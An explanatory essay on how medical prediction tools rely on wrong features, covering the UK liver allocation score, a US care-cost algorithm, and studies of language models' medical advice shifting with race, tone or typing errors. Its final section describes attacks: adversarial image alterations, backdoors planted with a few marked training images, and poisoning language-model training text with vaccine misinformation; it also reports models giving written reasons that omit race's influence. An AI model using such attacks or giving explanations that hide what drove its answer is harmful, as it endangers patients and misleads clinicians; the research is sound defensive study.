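The estimate of survival without a transplant comes from two formulas, one for patients with liver cancer and one for patients without it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, explains that the organisation's statisticians fitted the original cancer formula to data from 660 patients and the other to data from 3,859, all of whom had joined the transplant list by the end of 2012.

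Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients may have been younger than the others or healthier in other ways. The figures in the methods paper show that the cancer patients were older, with a median age of 58 against 53, but support the idea that they were healthier in other ways. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 against 57, and only 4% were in hospital when they joined the list, against 17% of the others. Many of them probably needed a transplant because of a tumour in a liver that still worked fairly well.

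An invented example shows how this could make cancer look protective. Both formulas are Cox models, a standard method for survival data. A Cox model starts with a baseline chance of survival, *S*<sub>0</sub>, and raises it to the power of the patient's relative risk, *r*:

*S* = *S*<sub>0</sub><sup>*r*</sup>.

Suppose the formula for patients without cancer has a baseline one-year survival of 80%, and a patient's bad blood results triple the risk. It predicts survival of 0.80<sup>3</sup>, or 51%. Suppose the cancer formula has a baseline of 90%, because its patients had healthier livers, and only doubles the risk for the same blood results, because few of its patients had results that bad. It predicts 0.90<sup>2</sup>, or 81%. If doctors find a tumour in this patient, the software switches to the cancer formula and predicts longer survival without a transplant, which moves the patient down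 the queue.

The choice of baseline may have added to the problem. Both formulas took account of the year a patient joined the list, and NHS Blood and Transplant found that the baseline varied greatly with the year chosen. For anyone who joined after 2012, the software used the earliest year in the data, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. The two groups therefore competed for livers on the basis of old survival curves from different years.

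The developers had anticipated a different problem, similar to the asthma problem. Before the scheme, hospitals generally gave livers to the patients in most need, so those at highest risk tended to leave the waiting list by getting a transplant. If the statisticians had simply stopped counting these patients on the day of the operation, the waiting list would have looked safer than it was. They corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who were still waiting.

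The cancer fault was harder to see than the asthma rule, which was visible as a single weight in a logistic regression. The liver formulas are also readable, but neither contains a weight that makes cancer look protective. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the problem appears only when someone runs simulated patients through the system.

The scheme's own monitoring committee noticed that, as a result, few cancer patients were getting offers. In November 2019, twenty months after the launch, its advisers agreed to set up a working group. The group compared 14 simulated versions of the system with what had happened in the scheme's first full financial year. The revised formulas went into use on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the advisers agreed to investigate.

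The harm to cancer patients is hard to measure. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 520 adults with liver cancer joined the list in the first three years. Some could still get a liver through their own transplant centre, outside the score, but those livers had a higher risk of failure. In April 2025 patient groups were still asking whether the correction had worked.

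The revision also introduced a smaller fault. The working group kept only statistically significant factors, which for patients without cancer included being an inpatient. In May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight for inpatient status to zero. Patients are in hospital partly because a doctor decided to admit them, so this feature resembles the orders that the sepsis alarm used as inputs, although that may not have been the committee's reason. Even if a feature predicts the outcome, doctors may not accept it as a reason to offer someone a liver, and a significance test can't show whether they would.

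### Why younger patients score lower

The cancer correction did not change how the score treats age. When researchers applied the score to patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, older patients scored far higher than younger ones, although the two groups were about equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
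|---|---|---|
| Alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from the first row. Five years is 1,826 days, and most patients of any age survive that long after a transplant, so the second row hardly differs between the groups. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its supporters had argued for adopting it mainly because it estimates survival after a transplant.

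The five-year limit understates how much younger patients stand to gain. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 40 years with a transplant and three without, and a 65-year-old would live for 12 years with one and one year without. The transplant would give the younger patient 37 more years and the older one 11. But when only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver.

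A patient group made this objection through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers had chosen five years because they did not have data for a longer period. According to Narayanan and colleagues, even when the developers mentioned the limit as a weakness in a 2024 paper, they did not say that it lowers the priority of younger patients.

The five-year limit does not explain why the formula predicts that younger patients will survive three times as long without a transplant as older patients whose disease is equally severe. Older people may die sooner with the same test results, but the data are weakest for this comparison because few patients are still waiting after two years. The 263 days estimated for older patients fall within the period that the records cover well, but the 861 days estimated for younger patients extend beyond it. PSC Support's *NLOS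 Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, treats the five-year limit and the weight given to age as separate problems.

The issue became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who had learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She found that doctors could not override the score and that she had no right of appeal. She then discovered an online calculator, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, which let her see how the score treated age.

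In the Edinburgh figures, many younger patients needed disease in the most urgent range before an offer became likely, while an offer could become likely for some older patients whose disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. That is too strong, because the health service counted younger patients who did get livers through the scheme.

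The patients affected may not die on the waiting list, but they can be ill for years. One patient quoted by PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, received a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, and was too ill to work by the second year. Doctors usually diagnose this bile duct disease in young adults, so a score that favours older patients also puts people with the disease at a disadvantage.

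### The case for the score

Its defenders point to a fall in deaths on the waiting list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that these deaths fell significantly in the first two years, with no loss of survival after transplants. Patients also lived longer from the day they joined the list. Death rates became more equal between age groups, so some of the shift towards older patients corrected an earlier disadvantage.

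These comparisons are between patients before and after two simultaneous changes. Livers began to go to the patients with the highest scores, and to patients anywhere in the country. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, or simply a better measure of need, explains the improvement. If so, the country could have had most of the benefit without the five-year calculation.

The improvement also looks less certain over a longer period. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. For each year since, NHS Blood and Transplant puts the figure between 6% and 12%, though the pandemic disrupted transplants during this period.

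The argument reached *The Lancet* in March 2023, five months after the cancer correction. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) called for more transparency. Rowe had been in the working group that revised the formulas. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) responded in July with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the response argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list.

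This may be a good reason for some cancer patients to wait longer than others, but it does not justify a formula that predicts longer survival because a patient has a tumour. If cancer makes a transplant less useful, the estimate of survival after a transplant should be lower, which doctors could then examine and dispute.

According to the same comment, Qu and Schmelzle objected in another letter that MELD, the critics' preferred measure of severity, has its own problems with cancer patients. Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe (2023) replied for the critics in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, published in the same issue.

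### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. In April the seven patient organisations asked it to have the calculation peer reviewed, reconsider the weight given to age, count years of life beyond the first five, and include quality of life.

The draft report largely met these requests. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025, the draft recommended that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a score based on need that would include more clinical factors and, if possible, quality of life. Patients could appeal, and a public tool would let them and their doctors calculate a score. The draft acknowledged that some changes to the existing scheme, agreed more than five years earlier, had still not taken effect.

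A score based on need would not count survival after a transplant, so it would drop the five-year calculation. Younger patients would no longer lose priority merely because their age makes them likely to survive a few years without a transplant. But they would also get no credit for the decades they stand to gain, so the change would answer only part of the objection from 2015.

In December 2025 the organisation's medical director for transplantation announced that the review was complete. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the critical letters, as one of two people who would lead the review's implementation. The latest version of the allocation policy had taken effect that October. Its listed changes concerned the rules for splitting a liver between two patients and the number of livers a centre may accept at once, and did not include any change to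 the score.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The care program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 also measured the wrong thing, but more data would not have helped. Health systems in the United States used its score to decide which patients to consider for care management, which gives people with complicated illnesses extra nursing, easier appointments and help coordinating their treatment. At the hospital in the study, patients with the top 3% of scores qualified for enrolment automatically. Doctors were prompted to consider enrolling patients who scored below that but above the 55th percentile.

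The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, when the program was already in use, so they could compare patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. The gap arose because the program was trained to predict cost, and care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

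To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three models on the same records, each to predict a different outcome, and checked which patients would be in each model's top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the label almost doubled the share of Black patients, without any change to the features. The better-known rise from 17.7% to 46.5% came from a different calculation, in which the researchers kept the original scores and replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.

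The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment with the company's data, so it does not show how many hospitals later used a corrected version. It is also not known how many patients became sicker because they missed out on the extra care.

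### Which of these are wrong features?

| Case | Cause | Wrong feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma scores | A mark in the image | Yes |
| Liver patients with cancer | Two formulas fitted to different patients | Yes |
| Younger liver patients | An outcome cut off at five years | Mostly no |
| Patients in the US program | Cost used as the label for need | No |

The ink and the tumour both raised a prediction for a reason that no doctor would accept, but the errors arose differently. The skin network probably learned to use ink from its training images, without anyone intending it. For the liver score, statisticians deliberately separated patients with cancer from the rest, and the error came from comparing the results of two formulas that had never been fitted together. The liver score's error was not shortcut learning in the usual sense, because neither formula relied on an easy substitute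 for the medical evidence.

Both faults can be detected by changing one input and recalculating the score. This works less well for age. A patient who enters a higher age in the calculator will see the score rise, but if older people do die sooner without a transplant, the higher score correctly answers the question of who gains most over five years, and the mistake is in asking that question. Age is a wrong feature only to the extent that its weight reflects sparse or biased waiting-list data. The US program had no race variable to change, and its other inputs were reasonable for predicting cost.

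Removing the feature is therefore not always a remedy. A skin classifier can ignore ink without losing anything of medical value. Narayanan and colleagues list removing age as one way to reduce the bias in the liver score, but they prefer to collect better data or to limit how far the ages of recipients may depart from what society considers fair. Even without age, the score would not count anything that happens after five years.

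More years of data can partly correct the transplant outcome but not the spending outcome, which would still measure only spending. By following its patients for longer, a transplant service can learn how many live for ten or twenty years with a new liver, and the UK now has more of this information than it had when it designed the score. The service cannot learn in the same way how long they would have lived without a transplant, because most people leave the waiting list within about two years and doctors cannot withhold livers to find out.

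## Do language models that give medical advice have the same weakness?

Language models also change their medical advice in response to details that should not matter, such as a patient's stated race, a typing error or the tone of a message. Many of these changes are small, but not all. Nearly all the evidence comes from test cases, not from patients who followed the advice.

The cause of a failure is harder to trace in a language model than in a sepsis alarm. Epic trained its alarm on one label, so researchers could check what correlated with that label in the records. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and then to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. The model can then answer thousands of medical questions, most of which never had a label, and outsiders can rarely search the text it learned from. Nobody can list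 the model's features either, because a patient's choice of words can reveal their sex, schooling or anxiety even if they mention none of them.

Testing for reliance is easier, because researchers can change one word, ask again and compare the answers. The main complication is that most models generate words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. Careful researchers therefore subtract the changes that occur when the question stays the same, or check whether the changes go mostly in one direction.

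Researchers can also alter a model's internal state. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) did this in three models whose weights are public. Changing the internal signal for gender changed predictions such as a patient's risk of depression, so the models were using gender, not just encoding it. That is not necessarily a fault, since depression is more common in women.

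### A word about the patient

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2-72B, on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had 24 versions with the same symptoms. One version did not describe the patient's background, and the others added a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". The models judged how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

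The effect on urgency was small. Across all nine models, the labels for Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients. Labels had a much larger effect on recommendations for mental health assessments. GPT-4o recommended these 73% more often for unhoused patients and 41% more often for transgender men. Qwen-2-72B's score for further testing was 7% higher for high-income patients.

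The version published in April 2025 used 1,000 cases and 1.7 million answers and found shifts in the same directions, according to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of those cases were real.

Some of these labels can matter medically, as age can for a hip fracture. A doctor might reasonably admit an unhoused patient who has nowhere to recover, or ask about their mental health. It is much harder to think of a medical reason to give a rich patient more scans for the same symptoms.

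Comparison with an unlabelled patient can also mislead, because doctors tend to mention that a patient is bisexual only when they think it bears on the complaint. A model may therefore have learned to treat the mention itself as a hint. A fairer test states the patient's sexual orientation in both versions.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, added a race to the patient descriptions in 120 emergency cases written up from real hospital records. For example, "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" in one version and "a 47-year-old White male" in another, with nothing else changed. Five open-weight models rated the urgency of each version on a five-level scale. The table shows how often the two versions got different ratings, out of 1,440 comparisons per model.

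| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 25 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93 | 24 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 11 |

The ratings agreed about 92% of the time. The disagreements favoured the Black version by about four to one, whereas chance alone would have split them about evenly.

These were the models' first answers. The study mainly tested whether a team of models would correct the bias, as developers sometimes hope. Five copies of one model read some or all of each other's answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their views into one decision. With five models, four rules for who reads whom and three repeats, there were 60 runs. The Black version received more urgent care on average in 57 of them, and the other three showed no difference. For each combination of model and rule, the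 average gap was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 would result if one Black patient in 20 were moved up one level.

The direction is very consistent, but the 60 runs are not independent tests because they all used the same 120 cases. A few borderline cases could account for much of the result. The gap is also small compared with the models' ordinary errors. In the half of the cases with a reference rating, the models' first answers were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. These answers were about equally accurate for both versions, so an audit that compared only accuracy would have missed the gap.

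The shift is in the opposite direction from the bias in the American care program, which gave Black patients less help than equally ill White patients. Wang and colleagues still consider the shift harmful, because emergency departments have limited capacity and the label doesn't indicate who needs emergency care.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Unlike a risk score, a language model can justify its advice in fluent prose. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3 and Mistral write a reason for each answer. The team's decision differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 reasons behind those decisions mentioned race.

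A doctor reading the answers would have found nothing wrong, because each was defensible for the patient described. The written reason is also generated text, and nothing in training guarantees that it identifies what influenced the answer. In this case, only comparing the versions revealed the cause, and a doctor in a hospital sees only one version.

Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing the word from the text it received, also helped little. Either change moved the gap by no more than about 0.02, because by then the other copies' ratings already reflected the label. Warning every copy about stereotypes made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Leaving race out from the start removed the gap, since the two versions were then identical, and accuracy hardly changed. Leaving it out is sensible when race is irrelevant, but other wording may still hint at it.

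Instructions may work better in some models. UCSF reports that in the published study by Omar's team, a prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

### Typing errors and tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested features that few people would think to check. They took about 200 patient messages, some from a medical forum on Reddit and others about invented cancer patients, and altered each in nine ways. The changes included typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, and a more anxious or more colourful tone. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages.

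The table shows how much more often changing the wording altered the advice on whether to manage the problem at home than repeating the original question did.

| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 |
| Anxious, uncertain tone | 9.8 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 |

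On average, the rewordings also made the models 4 to 5 points more likely to switch to recommending care at home. Most of these switches were wrong according to doctors' answers, which covered only part of the data. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. Gaps between the sexes remained even when the researchers removed every mention of gender and sorted patients by the gender the model guessed.

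A small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages to change their tone and gender, so some may have lost medical information. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) raises the same doubt about its own rewritten cases. In a different study, a doctor checked 60 model-written rewrites and found that eight (13%) had altered the urgency or content of the case. Errors at that rate could explain much of the effect of a colourful tone, but not the effect of extra spaces or lower case, because a simple program made those changes without altering the words. But Llama-3-8B also judged what each answer recommended, so some of the apparent changes in advice may be its mistakes.

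A later study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had ten doctors and five models judge cases with altered gender or tone. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

The researchers then kept only cases in which most doctors gave the same advice for both versions, which removes many of the rewrites that changed the case medically. Accuracy still fell by about 3.5 points for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, 13 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but only 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but it was unlikely to fall far because the researchers had chosen cases where most doctors' advice stayed the same.

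In this study the models tended to recommend too much care, and changed wording often made that worse. In the 2025 study, changed wording pushed models towards recommending too little. The two studies used different models, prompts and reference answers, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that tone makes advice unstable but does not shift it reliably in one direction. By contrast, the effect of race in *Disparity Laundering* was small and nearly always in the same direction.

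### Answers that barely use the image

Many language models now accept images, and developers test them with questions about X-rays, scans and tissue slides. A model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone, for example if the answer to questions phrased a certain way is nearly always "yes".

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, asked 400 such questions with the real image, with a plain grey image and with no image. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, and versions of it given further medical training. Two of these versions were trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers.

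| Model | Real image | Grey image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% |
| CORAL, rewarded for changing its answer when the image changes | 63.3% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

The model in the third row, which had trained on medical images, did almost as well without an image as with one. That training raised its accuracy by 2.3 points with the real image, which could be chance, and by 20 points without any image.

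The results with grey images make this less clear. Replacing the real image with a grey one lowered the original model's accuracy by 13 points and the third model's by 12.5, so training had barely changed the benefit of a real image over an empty one. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to guess reasonably when no image was attached. Either way, a real image added little. All four models correctly answered more than 40% of questions about a grey rectangle, although guessing explains part of that, because each question had a fixed set of possible answers.

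In a separate test, the team swapped each image for a similar one. The models' scores fell by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because the original answer might still be correct for the new image. Each replacement image came from a question with a different answer, but that question could also have asked something different.

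Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's score on one hospital's images and lower it on another's. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained the small medical model MedGemma-4B to read chest X-rays, first on 2,000 worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on 1,000 more X-rays. The second stage raised its score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by 23% on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, but lowered it by 19% on images from the NIH. A model that Nvidia had trained on about 50 times as much data showed the same pattern.

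The training images came from neither place, so the model had not simply memorised Stanford's scanners. But the training images used CheXpert's labelling system, and the NIH images used a different one. The model may have learned how CheXpert assigns labels instead of how to recognise disease. Each test set had only about 500 images, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Six fingers

Sometimes a model relies on what is usually true instead of examining the case it is given. Nearly everyone has five fingers on each hand, so a model that answers "five" without counting is nearly always right.

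*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers or two kidneys fused into one, and 100 matched images of ordinary anatomy. The models answered simple questions about what was visible.

| | Ordinary anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% |
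| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% |
| Three medical students | 91% | 83% |

Most of the mistakes were answers a person would guess without looking. The models counted five fingers in 74% of the hands with more than five, and two kidneys in 96% of the patients whose kidneys were fused into one.

Larger models did no better. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% for the smallest model and 25.9% for the largest, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet more time to reason changed accuracy by at most four points. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised most models' accuracy by 4 to 14 points, which still left a wide gap. When the models could answer "unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the rare images.

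These failures resemble those of the chest-drain model, which also scored well because most patients in its data fitted the pattern. Any given patient is unlikely to have anatomy this unusual, but a surgeon needs to know when one does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models in the table since the study. Newer models may count better, but the results for size and reasoning time are a reason to test this rather than assume it.

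### A chatbot in public use

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the product's first independent safety test. Researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone else played down the symptoms.

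The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of its answers to emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but did worse when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma case, it advised waiting even though its own explanation named early signs of respiratory failure.

The 51.6% is based on few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that only four of the 60 cases were unambiguously emergencies, so the figure represents 33 mistakes in 64 answers. ChatGPT Health made one mistake in the four answers to the baseline versions and 32 in the 60 answers to the other 15 versions. The added context may therefore have caused many of the mistakes, although four baseline answers are too few to be sure. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe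 side in a structured test*, also describe ChatGPT Health as susceptible to *social anchoring*, meaning that other people's opinions of the symptoms influenced its advice. OpenEvidence, the doctors' tool they tested, tended towards caution.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, but they gave other models all 16 versions of two of the emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times, so race, gender and another person's opinion did not affect its advice. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it only 16 times, and failures were especially common when someone had played down the symptoms. Both models came out within the same few months, so a newer model does not necessarily give more consistent advice.

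The required answer format could affect the advice more than anything about the patient. The original test made the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and did not allow it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared this format with free text on an asthma case of their own, running each model 25 times per format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care, the correct answer, four times when it had to choose a letter and every time in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it when choosing a letter but did so all 25 times in free text. Both Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

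Free text may not always be safer. On the original four emergencies, six models' answers were scored as not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original format and 50% of the time with free text. All of those free-text answers advised same-day care, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". That advice could be dangerous or reasonable, depending on the patient, and 60% of the free-text answers told the patient to seek more urgent help if a further check or symptom called for it. The test used a single message, so it cannot show what would have happened next.

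Invented cases in general could make a chatbot look either better or worse than it is. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the test messages gave exact durations and well-organised histories, and half included vital signs and laboratory results. Real patients leave things out, describe symptoms indirectly and worry about the wrong ones, but they can also answer questions.

### Real patients and current models

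Language models may be less fragile than older methods in some respects. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models handled missing data and distribution shifts in emergency triage better than conventional machine learning did. A model trained on a wide range of text perhaps depends less on the practices of one hospital. The same study also reports bias by sex and race.

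Most of the experiments in this section used older models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 are several generations behind, and even *Disparity Laundering*, from October 2026, tested models released in 2025 or earlier. The newest models in any of these studies, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026 and also have successors. But hospitals can keep running an open-weight model for years, so an old result can still describe a system in use.

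There is much less evidence from real patients. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, tested the models' triage on real emergency department data and noted that most earlier studies had used simulated or selected cases. Real records make the symptoms more realistic, but those patients had already received care, and no model's answer affected that care. Measuring harm would require following people who asked a chatbot for advice and finding out what they did next, which none of these studies did.

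## How can someone exploit a model's wrong feature?

If a model relies on a wrong feature, anyone who controls that feature can change the model's answer without changing the disease. They can alter an input when a hospital uses the model, or alter the training data so that the model learns a cue they have chosen. If the model follows written instructions, they can also hide one in an image or a record. Researchers have made all three attacks work in experiments. None of the studies described here documents such an attack on a model in clinical use, but American doctors and hospitals already adjust their billing records to get past insurers' checks.

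In the chest-drain example, editing the wrong feature changes the model's output more than editing the true sign of illness. Painting a drain into an X-ray, or erasing one, changes the model's odds of illness by a factor of 171, which is a change of 5.1 in the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Adding or removing the true sign of a collapsed lung changes the odds by a factor of only 16, or 2.8 in the log-odds.

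For a patient with neither the drain nor the sign, the model estimates a 3% chance of illness. Forging the sign would raise this to 30%, still below the 50% that sets off the alarm, but forging a drain would raise it to 82%. Erasing the drain from the X-ray of a patient who has both would lower the estimate from 99% to 30%, so the alarm would not go off. A radiologist who checked the lung would find no sign of tampering, because nobody had altered that part of the image.

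### Altering the input

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. A program then calculated which way to shift each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely, and shifted every pixel very slightly in that direction. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

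| Images | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Altered using the network itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered using a stand-in network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

The last row represents an attacker who has no access to the target network and practises on another one. The two networks had the same design, so the attack might work less well if the attacker didn't know the target's design. However, the researchers point out that most medical image models start from one of a few pretrained networks, which makes the design easy to guess.

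Tiny changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a simple model adds up 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of +0.0025 or −0.0025. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 in the direction of its weight moves the total by

100,000 × 0.0025 × 0.02 = 5,

about as much as the drain. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.02. This is why a network can cope well with ordinary noise and still fail completely when someone chooses the noise.

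Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute these failures to patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but are fragile and mean nothing to people. By that account, the patterns are wrong features in much the same sense as the drain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, and proposes judging them by whether they also help networks trained by other methods. The dispute matters for defence because, if the patterns carry real information, a network that ignores them should be less accurate. The general-purpose defences available in 2019 did reduce accuracy.

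The alteration can also look like ordinary image handling. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined uneven shading, contrast adjustments and compression to mislead general-purpose medical image models. For each image, the researchers searched for the most damaging settings that kept it similar to the original. The accuracy of one model, Rad-CLIP, fell from 85.5% to 28.0% on chest X-rays and from 93.0% to 50.5% on brain scans. Routine handling would rarely do this much damage, because its settings aren't chosen to mislead a model. Commercial language models asked to check the images for technical faults often failed to flag the altered ones.

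### Planting a shortcut in the training data

An attacker who can change the training data can create a shortcut. They add a cue to some of the training cases with a particular label, and the model learns to associate the cue with that label. This is a *backdoor*, because adding the same cue to a later case pushes the model towards that label.

An attacker can teach a model a false cue by marking very few training images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a few images of one class in standard collections of 50,000 or 60,000 small pictures. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the network's estimated probability for that class by more than 10 percentage points. With a pattern of strong random noise, as few as one to three marked training images were enough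 for the networks to learn the link. A 10-point rise will not always change the model's answer, so three images may not give an attacker full control. But a planted cue can evidently be far rarer than the drain, which was present in 900 of the 1,000 ill patients.

Planted and accidental shortcuts both arise because a cue correlates with the label in the training data. Training works the same way whether a hospital's routine or an attacker put the cue there. Planted shortcuts are much harder to detect.

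Suppose someone marks three of the 2,000 X-rays in the drain example, all from patients who are ill, and the developer sets aside a random 500 for testing. There is a 42% chance that none of the marked X-rays ends up in the test set. If one does, the model will probably label it correctly, and it will count as a success. External validation won't reveal the problem either, because X-rays from other hospitals don't have the mark. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, accuracy barely changed on ordinary test images but fell significantly on images with the pattern.

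The drain, by contrast, is visible in hundreds of images, and a developer who suspects it can compare patients with and without one. Relying on the drain also harms patients even if nobody knows about it, whereas a backdoor does little until someone presents the cue. But attackers can look for accidental shortcuts too, and both they and developers can learn from published audits which marks affect a model.

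### False medical claims in training text

Language models learn from web text, which anyone can publish. A team at New York University that includes the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann tested how false medical articles could affect these models. According to NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text.

Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that a team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) with misinformation about vaccines. The misinformation made up 0.001% of the tokens, or about 2,000 articles, and cost US$5 to generate. Models trained on the altered text produced 4.8% more harmful content but did just as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the original text.

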